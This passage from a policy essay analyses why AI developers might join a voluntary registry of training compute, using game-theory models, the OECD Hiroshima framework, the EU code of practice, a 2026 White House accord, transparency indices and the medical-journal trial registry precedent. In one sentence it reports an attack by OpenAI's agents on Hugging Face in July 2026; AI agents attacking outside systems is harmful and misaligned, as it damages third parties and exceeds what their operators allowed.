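If outsiders can instead read the entries for free, a developer gets 1 from each member's entry whether or not it joins. Joining adds only the 1 from its own entry and still costs 5, so the developer loses 4 by joining, however many others have joined. Nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although all ten would get 5 each if they all joined. A sponsor could no longer pay 10 and then stop. It would have to pay every member 4 a year, or 40 a year for all ten developers, for as long as the registry existed.

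Only benefits reserved for members create critical mass, and this conflicts with public access. How much a registry can give away depends on the share s of the benefit from others' entries that it keeps for members. If m others have joined, joining adds

1 + s·m − 5

This is zero at m = 4/s, so the critical mass is 1 + 4/s. That is five developers if the registry reserves everything, six if it reserves 80%, and nine if it reserves half. If it reserves less than 44%, members will leave even if all ten developers have joined.

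The benefit reserved for members can also be exposure to buyers. Anyone can browse Hugging Face, but only developers who upload a model there can have it found there. If more entries bring more buyers to a registry, each member's entry becomes more valuable as the membership grows, and outsiders get none of that benefit. A public registry could therefore have a critical mass if enough of its value to developers came from buyers' attention. This wouldn't reliably attract developers to a registry built mainly for investigators and officials, because most developers wouldn't join just to be easy to investigate. Such a registry would need to offer members something else, such as early warning of incidents at other companies.

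### Why a pact may stop growing

Developers could also agree to register as a group, a kind of pact that economists have studied mostly between countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty. A pact therefore lasts only if no member would do better by leaving, and it stops growing when no outsider would do better by joining.

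As a simplified example, suppose the cost of joining the open registry is lowered to 4.5 to avoid ties. Five developers agree to register together, and to stop if registering no longer benefits them as a group. Each gets 5 from the five entries, which leaves 0.5 after the cost of joining. If one left, the remaining four would each get only 4, less than the cost, so they would stop registering and the one that left would get nothing. Nobody therefore has a reason to leave. A sixth developer would not join, because it already gets 5 by reading the entries for free and would be left with only 1.5 if it registered.

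The pact therefore stays at five members, who get 0.5 each, while the five outsiders get 5 each. The members-only registry, by contrast, started growing at five members.

Barrett examined two more elaborate models, one of which lets countries respond to each other's behaviour over an unlimited time. In both, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. This result is more discouraging for a registry meant to include hundreds of small developers than for one that needs six large ones. The models' assumptions also fit companies less well than countries, because companies in one country can sign a contract that a court will enforce, if it doesn't break competition law, and a government can compel them all to join.

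The theory also predicts too little cooperation in some cases. Osmani and Tol point out that the standard model can't explain treaties with high membership, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries probably joined partly because the protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it. The ozone layer protects every country, but members could keep this trade to themselves.

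### Developers with different thresholds

The ten developers above are identical, so they are all waiting for the same number of others to join, which makes starting the registry as hard as possible. Among real developers, some would register alone for the publicity, while others would wait until nearly everyone else had joined.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978), a sociology paper, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. Suppose the ten developers have thresholds from 0 to 9. The developer with threshold 0 registers unprompted. This prompts the developer with threshold 1 to register, those two prompt the developer with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined.

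Now suppose the developer with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first developer registers as before, but nobody is willing to be second, so the registry stays at one member. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

Granovetter's own example is a crowd of 100 people with riot thresholds from 0 to 99. The same change to a single person turns a riot of 100 into one person breaking a window. He expresses the process as

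r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people who have acted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group of ten developers, it stops at 10%, because only one has a threshold of 10% or less.

It is therefore risky to judge what developers think of a registry from how many have joined. Nine of these ten developers have the same thresholds as in the field where everyone joined, yet the registry has only one member and looks as if the industry has rejected it. A sponsor could fix this by persuading just one of the nine non-members to register. Any developer with threshold 2 that hadn't already joined would then do so, and the rest would follow.

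Two countries could launch the same registry for similar industries and get opposite results by chance. Granovetter imagines crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. The chance that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of zero is 37%, and the chance that it contains one such person but nobody who would follow them is about 14%. So about half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city.

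A field with some enthusiasts and some opponents may produce a larger registry than a field of mildly favourable developers. In Granovetter's model of a riot, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they do. When he gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and a small spread, about six rioted. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, nearly all of them did, because enough people had low thresholds to set off the rest.

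People also pay more attention to some members than to others. In another of his examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and a woman in the crowd has a threshold of 50%. Twenty of the 100 are her friends, and 15 of those friends have joined. If she counts each friend twice, the total becomes 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins. A leading AI developer presumably gives more weight to its closest rival than to fifty start-ups.

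Nobody has measured developers' thresholds for joining a registry, so the model can't predict how many would join. It also leaves out developers who quit and assumes that everyone knows who has joined. A public list of members would make that assumption true.

### Waiting for rivals to move

These developers look only at who has already joined. If they could also predict what others would do next, they might start joining without help. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms deciding in turn whether to switch to a new technical standard will switch whenever that is better for all of them, provided they want the same thing and all know it.

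In the members-only registry, the tenth developer will join if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will join if eight have, and so on back to the first. The first developer can therefore accept a temporary loss of 4, knowing that it will soon have 5.

Farrell and Saloner also found that this can fail when firms are unsure of each other's preferences. Each may then wait for another to go first, even if they would all prefer to switch. For the first member of the registry, the gamble is between gaining 5 if everyone follows and losing 4 if nobody does. With p as the chance that everyone follows, joining first beats never joining if

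5p − 4(1 − p) > 0, so p > 4/9

To join first, a developer needs to be at least 44% sure that the others will follow. Even one that is 80% sure may hold back, because every developer would prefer to join after a rival has taken the risk.

Employees of AI developers have described the same problem with slowing down AI research, where the stakes are higher. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", in a comment quoted by Business Standard's *Why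 over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

Slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice for a developer than filling in a registry entry, so a developer should need far fewer others to have joined before it registers. The statement is more relevant as an example of how rivals can learn each other's preferences. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought its main value was the shared awareness that coordination was needed. But it showed only roughly what the signatories wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, but the statement only made a request to the government and didn't commit any company to anything.

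### A few very large developers

One large member can be worth several small ones. Suppose one of the ten developers is so widely used that its entry is worth 4 to every other member, while the other nine entries are still worth 1 each. If the large developer joins the members-only registry, the first small one to follow gets 1 from its own entry and 4 from the large one's, and breaks even. The next gains 1, and the rest follow. A sponsor needs to pay only the large developer's initial loss of 4, compared with 10 when the developers were equal. Without the large developer, the small ones still need a group of five to break even.

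The large developer may be the hardest to persuade, though, since it probably has more valuable secrets. If joining would take 12 from it and give it 10, it won't join even when the other nine have. The nine can run a stable registry without it and end up with 4 each, but buyers won't find the most popular models there. If the large developer joined, the nine would have 8 each, so they would gain 36 in total by making up its loss of 2, perhaps by dropping the field it most objects to.

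Large companies may also dislike common formats for competitive reasons. In a 1985 model of markets where products become more valuable as more people use them, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility with rivals' products, while weaker firms tend to favour it. The model assumes that buyers correctly predict how large each network will be. It applies only loosely to a registry, which doesn't make models work together, but a developer has less reason to want a form that lets buyers compare every model if they already trust its own documentation.

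Research on climate treaties also suggests starting with the largest participants. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports a model in which negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters helps, but splitting all the world's countries into smaller negotiating groups doesn't. In the model, emissions still fall if the talks among large emitters produce two or three competing treaties. A registry that began with the half-dozen largest developers would cover a large share of use, but it would not cover the long chains of derived models that investigators need.

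Amodei argues that market leaders also influence others by example, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down why she did so. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but works to some extent for others.

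Anthropic benefits if people believe this, and Amodei gives no figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Rival companies would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Such a mistake would help a registry at first, because developers would join believing that recruits or customers cared. They might leave once they noticed that few of them cared.

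### Pledges that bind only if others sign

A developer can avoid the risk of going first by promising to register only if enough others promise too. Suppose the ten developers can sign a pledge that takes effect once five have signed. If only three sign, nobody registers or loses anything. If seven sign, each signer gets 2. In the members-only registry, signing never leaves a developer worse off than staying out, so waiting no longer has any advantage.

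Developers could also each state how many others must join before they will. In the field where two developers have threshold 2, the registry stopped at one member because nobody would be second. If all ten instead promised a neutral organisation, in confidence, to join once their thresholds were met, it would see that a registry of ten satisfies everyone, including the developer that wants nine others, and all ten could register on the same day. This works only if the promises are binding and developers don't exaggerate their thresholds.

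A conditional pledge is less effective for an open registry, because each developer would still prefer to read the others' entries without signing. If the pledge takes effect once seven of the ten developers sign, it may well attract exactly seven, with each developer hoping to be one of the three that stay out. Requiring all ten signatures prevents free riding but lets any one developer block the registry.

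Treaties commonly take effect only after enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications, from parties that accounted for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect on schedule in January 1989.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, took longer. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36%, rejected it in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which had about 17%, because the remaining countries accounted for less than half. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. The condition protected early signatories from having to act alone, but it gave Russia a veto for more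 than three years. It also didn't prevent Canada from withdrawing in 2011.

AI leaders have made statements that resemble conditional pledges, mostly about slowing development. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Requiring every other big company to be willing is the highest possible threshold in Granovetter's terms, and Hassabis was giving an opinion, not making a promise.

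In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic, on its own and immediately, to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He wrote that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination across the industry, some of it with government support because of legal obstacles. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

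Other developers followed the unconditional commitment. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, committing to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). By early December, the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

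This is only weak evidence that a developer with threshold 0 brought in others, because an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July had alarmed the whole industry at once, and the government organised the accord. An auditor that a company hires may also have much less access than an evaluator with a staff badge.

The coordinated part of the plan had made less progress. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. Anthropic then acted alone again. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said its own pause in September had hurt it competitively and called for common standards so that careful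 companies wouldn't fall behind.

A pledge to register if enough other developers do should be easier to arrange than a similar pledge to slow down. Rivals can see within a day whether a promised entry exists, but checking that a company has slowed its research requires inspectors. The pledge would still need to specify how many developers must join, by when, and what counts as a complete entry. Because a few companies account for most use, it should probably also require that those joining represent a minimum share of use. Otherwise, ten small developers could trigger the pledge without any of the companies whose models most people use.

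## Which AI developers have joined voluntary schemes

There doesn't seem to be a voluntary registry of training compute, so no developer has yet had to decide whether to join one. The closest records each lack something essential. Hugging Face's model pages omit most of the closed models that companies sell as online services. Nvidia's opt-in software would show where chips are but not what they computed. Epoch AI's catalogue is compiled by outsiders rather than developers.

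Developers' decisions about whether to join other voluntary schemes are the best available guide to who would join a registry. The most informative schemes are the Hiroshima framework run by the OECD, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026.

### What a Hiroshima report contains

The Hiroshima framework is the oldest of the three. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed its first round in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They say any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI can report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments), or in another country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China doesn't fall into any of these groups, so DeepSeek and Alibaba can't report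 from there.

The OECD's 2025 questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked companies to report on their organisation rather than on individual models. It asked how a company tests its systems, protects its model weights, handles incidents and governs itself. It didn't ask for training compute, the number of parameters or the parent model. It asked whether the company provides information about its training data sources, but only "as appropriate".

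The 2026 questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, still has no question about compute. To report how they disclose their data sources, developers tick boxes such as public documentation, protected sharing and reporting to regulators, then provide links to anything public. A developer that shares its list of sources only with a regulator can therefore answer truthfully without naming any publicly. An optional question covers the staff time and annual expense of compliance. If enough members answer it, the OECD will have better data on both than anyone has now.

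According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they don't assess whether the answers are true. The OECD can ask for supporting evidence in private, and it can remove an organisation that gave false information, acted against its own report or let more than a year pass without filing a new one.

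### From 19 reports to 31

The OECD's reporting framework opened in February 2025 with 13 companies promising to take part, which Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists. Twelve of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, reported by the end of April, and Amazon reported at the end of October. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first round of 19 reports, and six more organisations brought the total for 2025 to 25.

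The OECD released the simpler second version in May 2026. It lets each organisation say whether it develops models, builds applications or only uses AI, and it replaces some essay questions with tick boxes. In its launch announcement, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to report. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, and the OECD's public list had four more by 19 November.

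Promises to report have been much less reliable in 2026 than in 2025. I compared the names on the two lists, and only about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations that promised a report had one listed by 19 November. Mistral and Amazon were among those that didn't. Some may just be late, since the OECD accepts reports all year and will include those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. Anthropic reported without being on the list of promises. Counting pledges would therefore be a poor substitute for counting entries in any registry.

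Of the 19 organisations in the first round, 14 had reported again by 19 November 2026. The five that hadn't were SoftBank, Preferred Networks, AI21, KYP.ai and West Lake, a US research and education firm. Under the yearly rule they were at least six months overdue, but their 2025 reports were still on the OECD's site. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and KYP.ai had promised in May to report again. Two of the six organisations that joined later in 2025, Hitachi and Infosys, had also reported again.

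The 31 reports came from 16 returning organisations and 15 new ones. Nine of the new ones were French, whereas no French organisation had reported the year before. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process during its own G7 presidency, accounted for nine of the 25 reports in 2025. This looks like the effect of host governments encouraging their own companies, but the published record isn't enough to distinguish that from the effect of a simpler form or the work of trade associations.

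The scheme grew more among organisations that use AI than among those that build the largest models. Its 31 members include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a Korean preparatory school. Only three members, or about one in ten, are among the five leading developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. These three are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Including Microsoft and Cohere, which also train their own large language models, raises the share to about one in six. Some of the Japanese members train smaller models.

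The same three leading developers also reported in the first round. The number of reports rose from 19 to 31, but none of the missing leading developers joined. Meta and xAI haven't reported in either year, and neither is among the organisations that promised to. The growth in reports was partly deliberate, since the OECD (2026) said the revision would extend the framework's reach beyond large model developers. As a result, the number of members is almost no guide to how much of frontier AI the framework covers.

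### Full reports with little in them

Bogen and colleagues found that the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave results such as error rates. Most companies also did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do.

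A report's length isn't very informative either. Bogen and colleagues list Amazon's report at 23 pages and Hitachi's at 18. Anthropic's 2025 report had ten, but several of its answers refer the reader to sections of the company's Transparency Hub, which may hold more detail than another company's full answer. Anthropic can change those sections at any time, so a registry would need to store a dated copy of what the company relied on when it reported.

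Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and referred readers to documents they controlled. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a leading developer has the most to lose from disclosure. The companies may also have wanted to save effort, since they already publish long documents and have little reason to rewrite them for the OECD.

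The boxes in the second version make answers easier to count. For example, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system around the model, such as the tools and data it can reach. These figures don't show how common the practices are among companies that stayed out, and the OECD hasn't checked whether the members follow them.

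### The EU code and its partial signature

The EU's code of practice comes closer to a compute registry because it includes a standard form where developers record each model's size, its training compute, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer keeps the completed form and gives it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, so the public never sees the compute figure. Companies that build on the model get less of this information.

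Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign it. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. By early August 2025, the Commission listed about two dozen full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Arab 48's October 2026 news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* still lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them.

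Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. It did not sign the transparency chapter, which contains the form with the compute field. No Chinese developer was on the August 2025 list of signatories, although the code did not exclude them.

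Signing the code has a legal advantage that joining the Hiroshima framework can't offer. The AI Act requires developers to document their models whether or not they sign. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while other developers have to show this another way. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and that other developers may get more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

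Developers that sign the code are choosing how to meet a legal duty they already have, so their signatures don't reliably show whether developers would disclose compute voluntarily. Signing may save a company work, since the law requires much of the paperwork anyway. Meta's refusal shows that saving work isn't enough to persuade a developer that expects the code to require more than the law does.

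The regulator can still question companies that stay out. In late August 2026, the Commission asked companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. Arab 48 reports that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request doesn't mean that it suspects a breach.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has far fewer members than the other two schemes, but they are unusually important. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and it isn't legally enforceable. President Trump signed it alongside the company leaders, so it seems to have begun with an invited group, whereas the OECD and the Commission let companies apply.

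The reported terms include no commitment by the companies to publish their training compute or list their models. The promised auditors could in principle check far more than the OECD's staff do, because they could examine a company's internal records. Buyers and investigators would still have nothing to look up unless the companies or the auditors published the findings.

The table compares the three schemes for some of the best-known model developers.

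| Developer | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, by 19 November 2026 | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Amazon | yes | promised, not filed | yes | no |
| Mistral | no | promised, not filed | yes | no |
| IBM | no | no | yes | no |
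| xAI | no | no | safety chapter only | yes |
| Meta | no | no | refused | yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | not eligible | not eligible | no | no |

### Members, compute and completed fields

The Hiroshima framework has the most members of the three schemes, though the ranking changes under other measures. It received 31 reports in the 2026 round, while the EU code has about two dozen full signatures and the accord has six.

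The accord covers the most compute. The five leading developers in Epoch AI's estimates all belong to companies that signed it, and together they used about 38% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Three of the five, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, file Hiroshima reports and signed the whole EU code. They accounted for 74% of the five developers' compute and 28% of the world's. Including xAI, which signed one chapter of the code, raises the code's share of the five developers' compute to 84%. The schemes' other members would add to these figures, but Epoch AI's estimates for developers cover only these five.

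These percentages describe how much compute the members use, which nobody has registered. A compute registry's coverage should be measured by how many members have entered a correct and current figure. For the Hiroshima framework, that number is zero by design. The EU code may have led every full signatory to write down its training compute, but only the developers and the AI Office can know. The accord has the best coverage by compute but would contribute no entries. Each of these schemes covers most of the companies in frontier AI, but not most of the information a compute registry would need.

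### How much developers publish

Companies can also publish information without joining a scheme, so disclosure has to be measured separately. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators on which they have disclosed enough. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. In the first edition, they included the amount of compute, the hardware and the energy used, as well as the size, sources and copyright status of the training data.

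| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found companies most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. A registry of compute and provenance would need the first two. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14.

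The drop from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much disclosure declined, because the 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Much of the earlier 21-point increase came from the 2024 edition's reporting process, in which the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports. On average, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. This suggests that developers will publish considerably more when they are asked precise questions and scored on their answers.

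The index also shows that the companies that join voluntary schemes are not always the most open. IBM had by far the best score but has never filed a Hiroshima report, so a buyer who used the OECD's list as a guide to openness would miss it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, and all five ended up in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

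Other reviews found similar gaps in 2026. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a review of 13 providers by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. More was known than ever about how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs, but not about how common harms and serious incidents were. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. Some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its grades warrant some caution, but readers can easily check whether a framework contains a numerical threshold.

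### Outside estimates of training compute

Epoch AI's catalogue includes developers that have joined no voluntary scheme, because it doesn't depend on their cooperation. If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI can use that figure. Otherwise, it applies the rule of six or calculates the compute from the hardware. If the developer has published too little for either method, as a last resort Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is better known.

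Comparing test scores is the weakest way to estimate training compute. Suppose a new model scores between two older ones that were trained with 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer trained it about as efficiently as the others, it probably used an amount in that range. But training methods improve, and a developer with an unusually good method could reach the same score with much less compute, so the comparison would overestimate how much it used.

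Because of these methods, a compute figure in the catalogue doesn't mean that the developer published one. The share of notable models with a figure measures how many Epoch AI could estimate, and it will always be at least as high as the share whose developers disclosed their compute. Counting only the figures that developers state themselves would understate disclosure, because it would leave out models such as DeepSeek-V4, whose compute anyone can calculate from the published numbers of parameters and tokens.

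Public estimates of a model's compute can be too imprecise to show whether it exceeds a reporting threshold. Even a confident estimate has a margin of a factor of three. If the estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the model was above a threshold of 10^25. The estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^25 for the whole range to lie above that threshold. A speculative estimate, with a margin of a factor of about 31, would have to exceed about 3 × 10^26.

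Averages are much more accurate than single estimates. Suppose someone wants the typical compute of 30 models, each with a confident estimate, and the errors are independent. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The error in the geometric average, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, shrinks from a factor of 3 to

3^(1/√30) ≈ 1.2

or about 20%. With 30 speculative estimates, it would still be a factor of about 1.9. The calculation is optimistic, because some errors are shared. If Epoch AI assumed that every developer got 40% of peak speed from its chips and the truth was 30%, all the estimates that rely on this assumption would be a third too high, and adding more models wouldn't help.

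Outside estimates can replace a registry fairly well for tracking the growth of training compute, as long as the models are public and many of their developers publish the information needed to make them. They can also serve as a rough first filter for a reporting threshold. However, they can't supply an emergency contact or include a model that nobody has announced. If developers disclosed less, both the estimates and voluntary registries would get worse.

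The estimates give some developers slightly less reason to avoid registering. If competitors can already estimate a model's compute to within a factor of three, they learn less from the exact figure than they would without an estimate. Developers whose models have only speculative estimates would reveal the most by registering.

### What seems to bring developers in

The evidence most clearly supports legal advantage as a reason for joining. Mistral and IBM signed the EU code but hadn't filed a Hiroshima report with the OECD by November 2026, and Amazon hadn't filed one for that year either. The code requires more sensitive information than the OECD report does, so the burden of disclosure alone can't explain why they chose it. A company that sells in Europe needs a way to show that it follows the AI Act, and an OECD report doesn't certify anything.

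Attention from governments also seems to influence whether developers join. In interviews for the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, which covered 11 of the first 19 organisations, members said they wrote their reports partly for governments and international bodies, hoping to gain trust and influence future rules. Meta and xAI had stayed out of the OECD's scheme for a year and a half but signed the White House accord on the day it launched. Both are American companies with a great deal to gain or lose from the US government. However, the accord also followed a summer of alarming AI incidents, so their decision to sign can't be attributed to government attention alone.

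Business customers are another likely influence. The members interviewed also had corporate clients and partners in mind, and many of the companies that reported twice, such as Salesforce, NEC, Fujitsu and Infosys, sell mainly to other organisations. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it would gain less from reassuring corporate buyers. This is only a correlation, and nobody has shown that a customer chose a supplier because of its Hiroshima report. In Bogen and colleagues' survey, which drew 110 responses from people working on AI, about half of respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Most buyers are probably less aware of it.

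Some of the internal benefits don't depend on anyone reading the report. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that members benefited internally from the process. Bogen and colleagues say that writing the report helps a company find gaps and settle who is responsible for what. But a company gets most of this from the first report, and could get it without publishing anything.

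There is little sign that rivals' participation is enough to bring in the remaining developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had all filed Hiroshima reports by the end of April 2025, but nineteen months later neither Meta nor xAI had done so. Under the earlier threshold model, either Meta and xAI need many more companies to join first, or their decision doesn't depend on the number of members. The second seems more likely, because the reports are public and Meta can read its rivals' answers without filing its own.

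Members also seem reluctant to be compared. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but Bogen and colleagues note that participants objected. This is understandable, since comparison would hurt companies with weak practices, but without it those with strong practices can't stand out. Familiarity with the scheme didn't guarantee participation, as fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework filed a report in the first round.

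A voluntary compute registry would probably attract fewer leading developers than the Hiroshima framework if it offered nothing more in return. The framework lets developers choose how much to reveal and doesn't require a compute figure, yet only three of the five have joined. A compute registry would require much less writing, though. Developers that follow the EU code's transparency chapter should already have the figure in a completed form. Copying it would take minutes, so if they declined, the reason would most likely be secrecy or fear of regulation.

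## Registration as a condition of sale, publication or access

A developer that gains nothing from a registry may still register if a customer, publisher or supplier refuses to deal with unregistered developers. Without needing a new law, medical journals filled a registry of clinical trials by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and web browsers got website certificates into public logs by rejecting unlogged ones.

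### What a gatekeeper needs

A gatekeeper is a party that developers depend on and that deals only with registered developers. It can raise coverage only if developers find it hard to avoid, registration is easy to check, its threat to refuse unregistered developers is credible, and its rivals refuse them too.

A rough formula shows how these work together. Suppose a developer earns V a year, and a share b of that comes through the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper looks for a registry entry with probability k and, if it finds none, turns the developer away with probability q. The developer then recovers a share d of the lost income from the gatekeeper's rivals. By staying out of the registry, it can expect to lose

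V · b · k · q · (1 − d)

A developer registers if its expected loss from staying out, V × b × k × q × (1 − d), is more than the net cost of registering. Let V be 100 and the net cost 4, which is what a developer lost by joining the open registry in the ten-developer example. If b, k, q and 1 − d are all 90%, a developer that stays out loses about 66. If they are all 50%, it loses about 6, so it still registers. At 40% it loses less than 3, so it stays out. Because the terms multiply, a gatekeeper that completely fails one requirement has no effect, however well it meets the other three.

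The formula doesn't include the number of developers already registered. A gatekeeper can therefore bring in the first developer as easily as the tenth, and the registry doesn't need to reach a critical mass.

### Medical journals and unregistered trials

Researchers can hide a failed clinical trial by never publishing it, which gives doctors too favourable a picture of the treatment. If they have to register every trial when it starts, outsiders can see which trials never reported results.

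The main US registry of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. A 1997 law required registration of trials that tested new drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions under an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Registration of other trials was voluntary.

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers had to register any trial starting on or after 1 July 2005 before enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September that year to register trials already under way. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, an approved registry had to belong to a non-profit organisation, be free for anyone to search and collect a minimum set of fields. Only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified at the time, so editors had a single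 place to check. Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared extra work and harm to competition.

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports the number of entries before the September deadline and four weeks after it. The table covers only trials that tested a treatment.

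| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1-fold |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3-fold |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 18-fold |
| Total | 11,025 | 19,355 | 1.8-fold |

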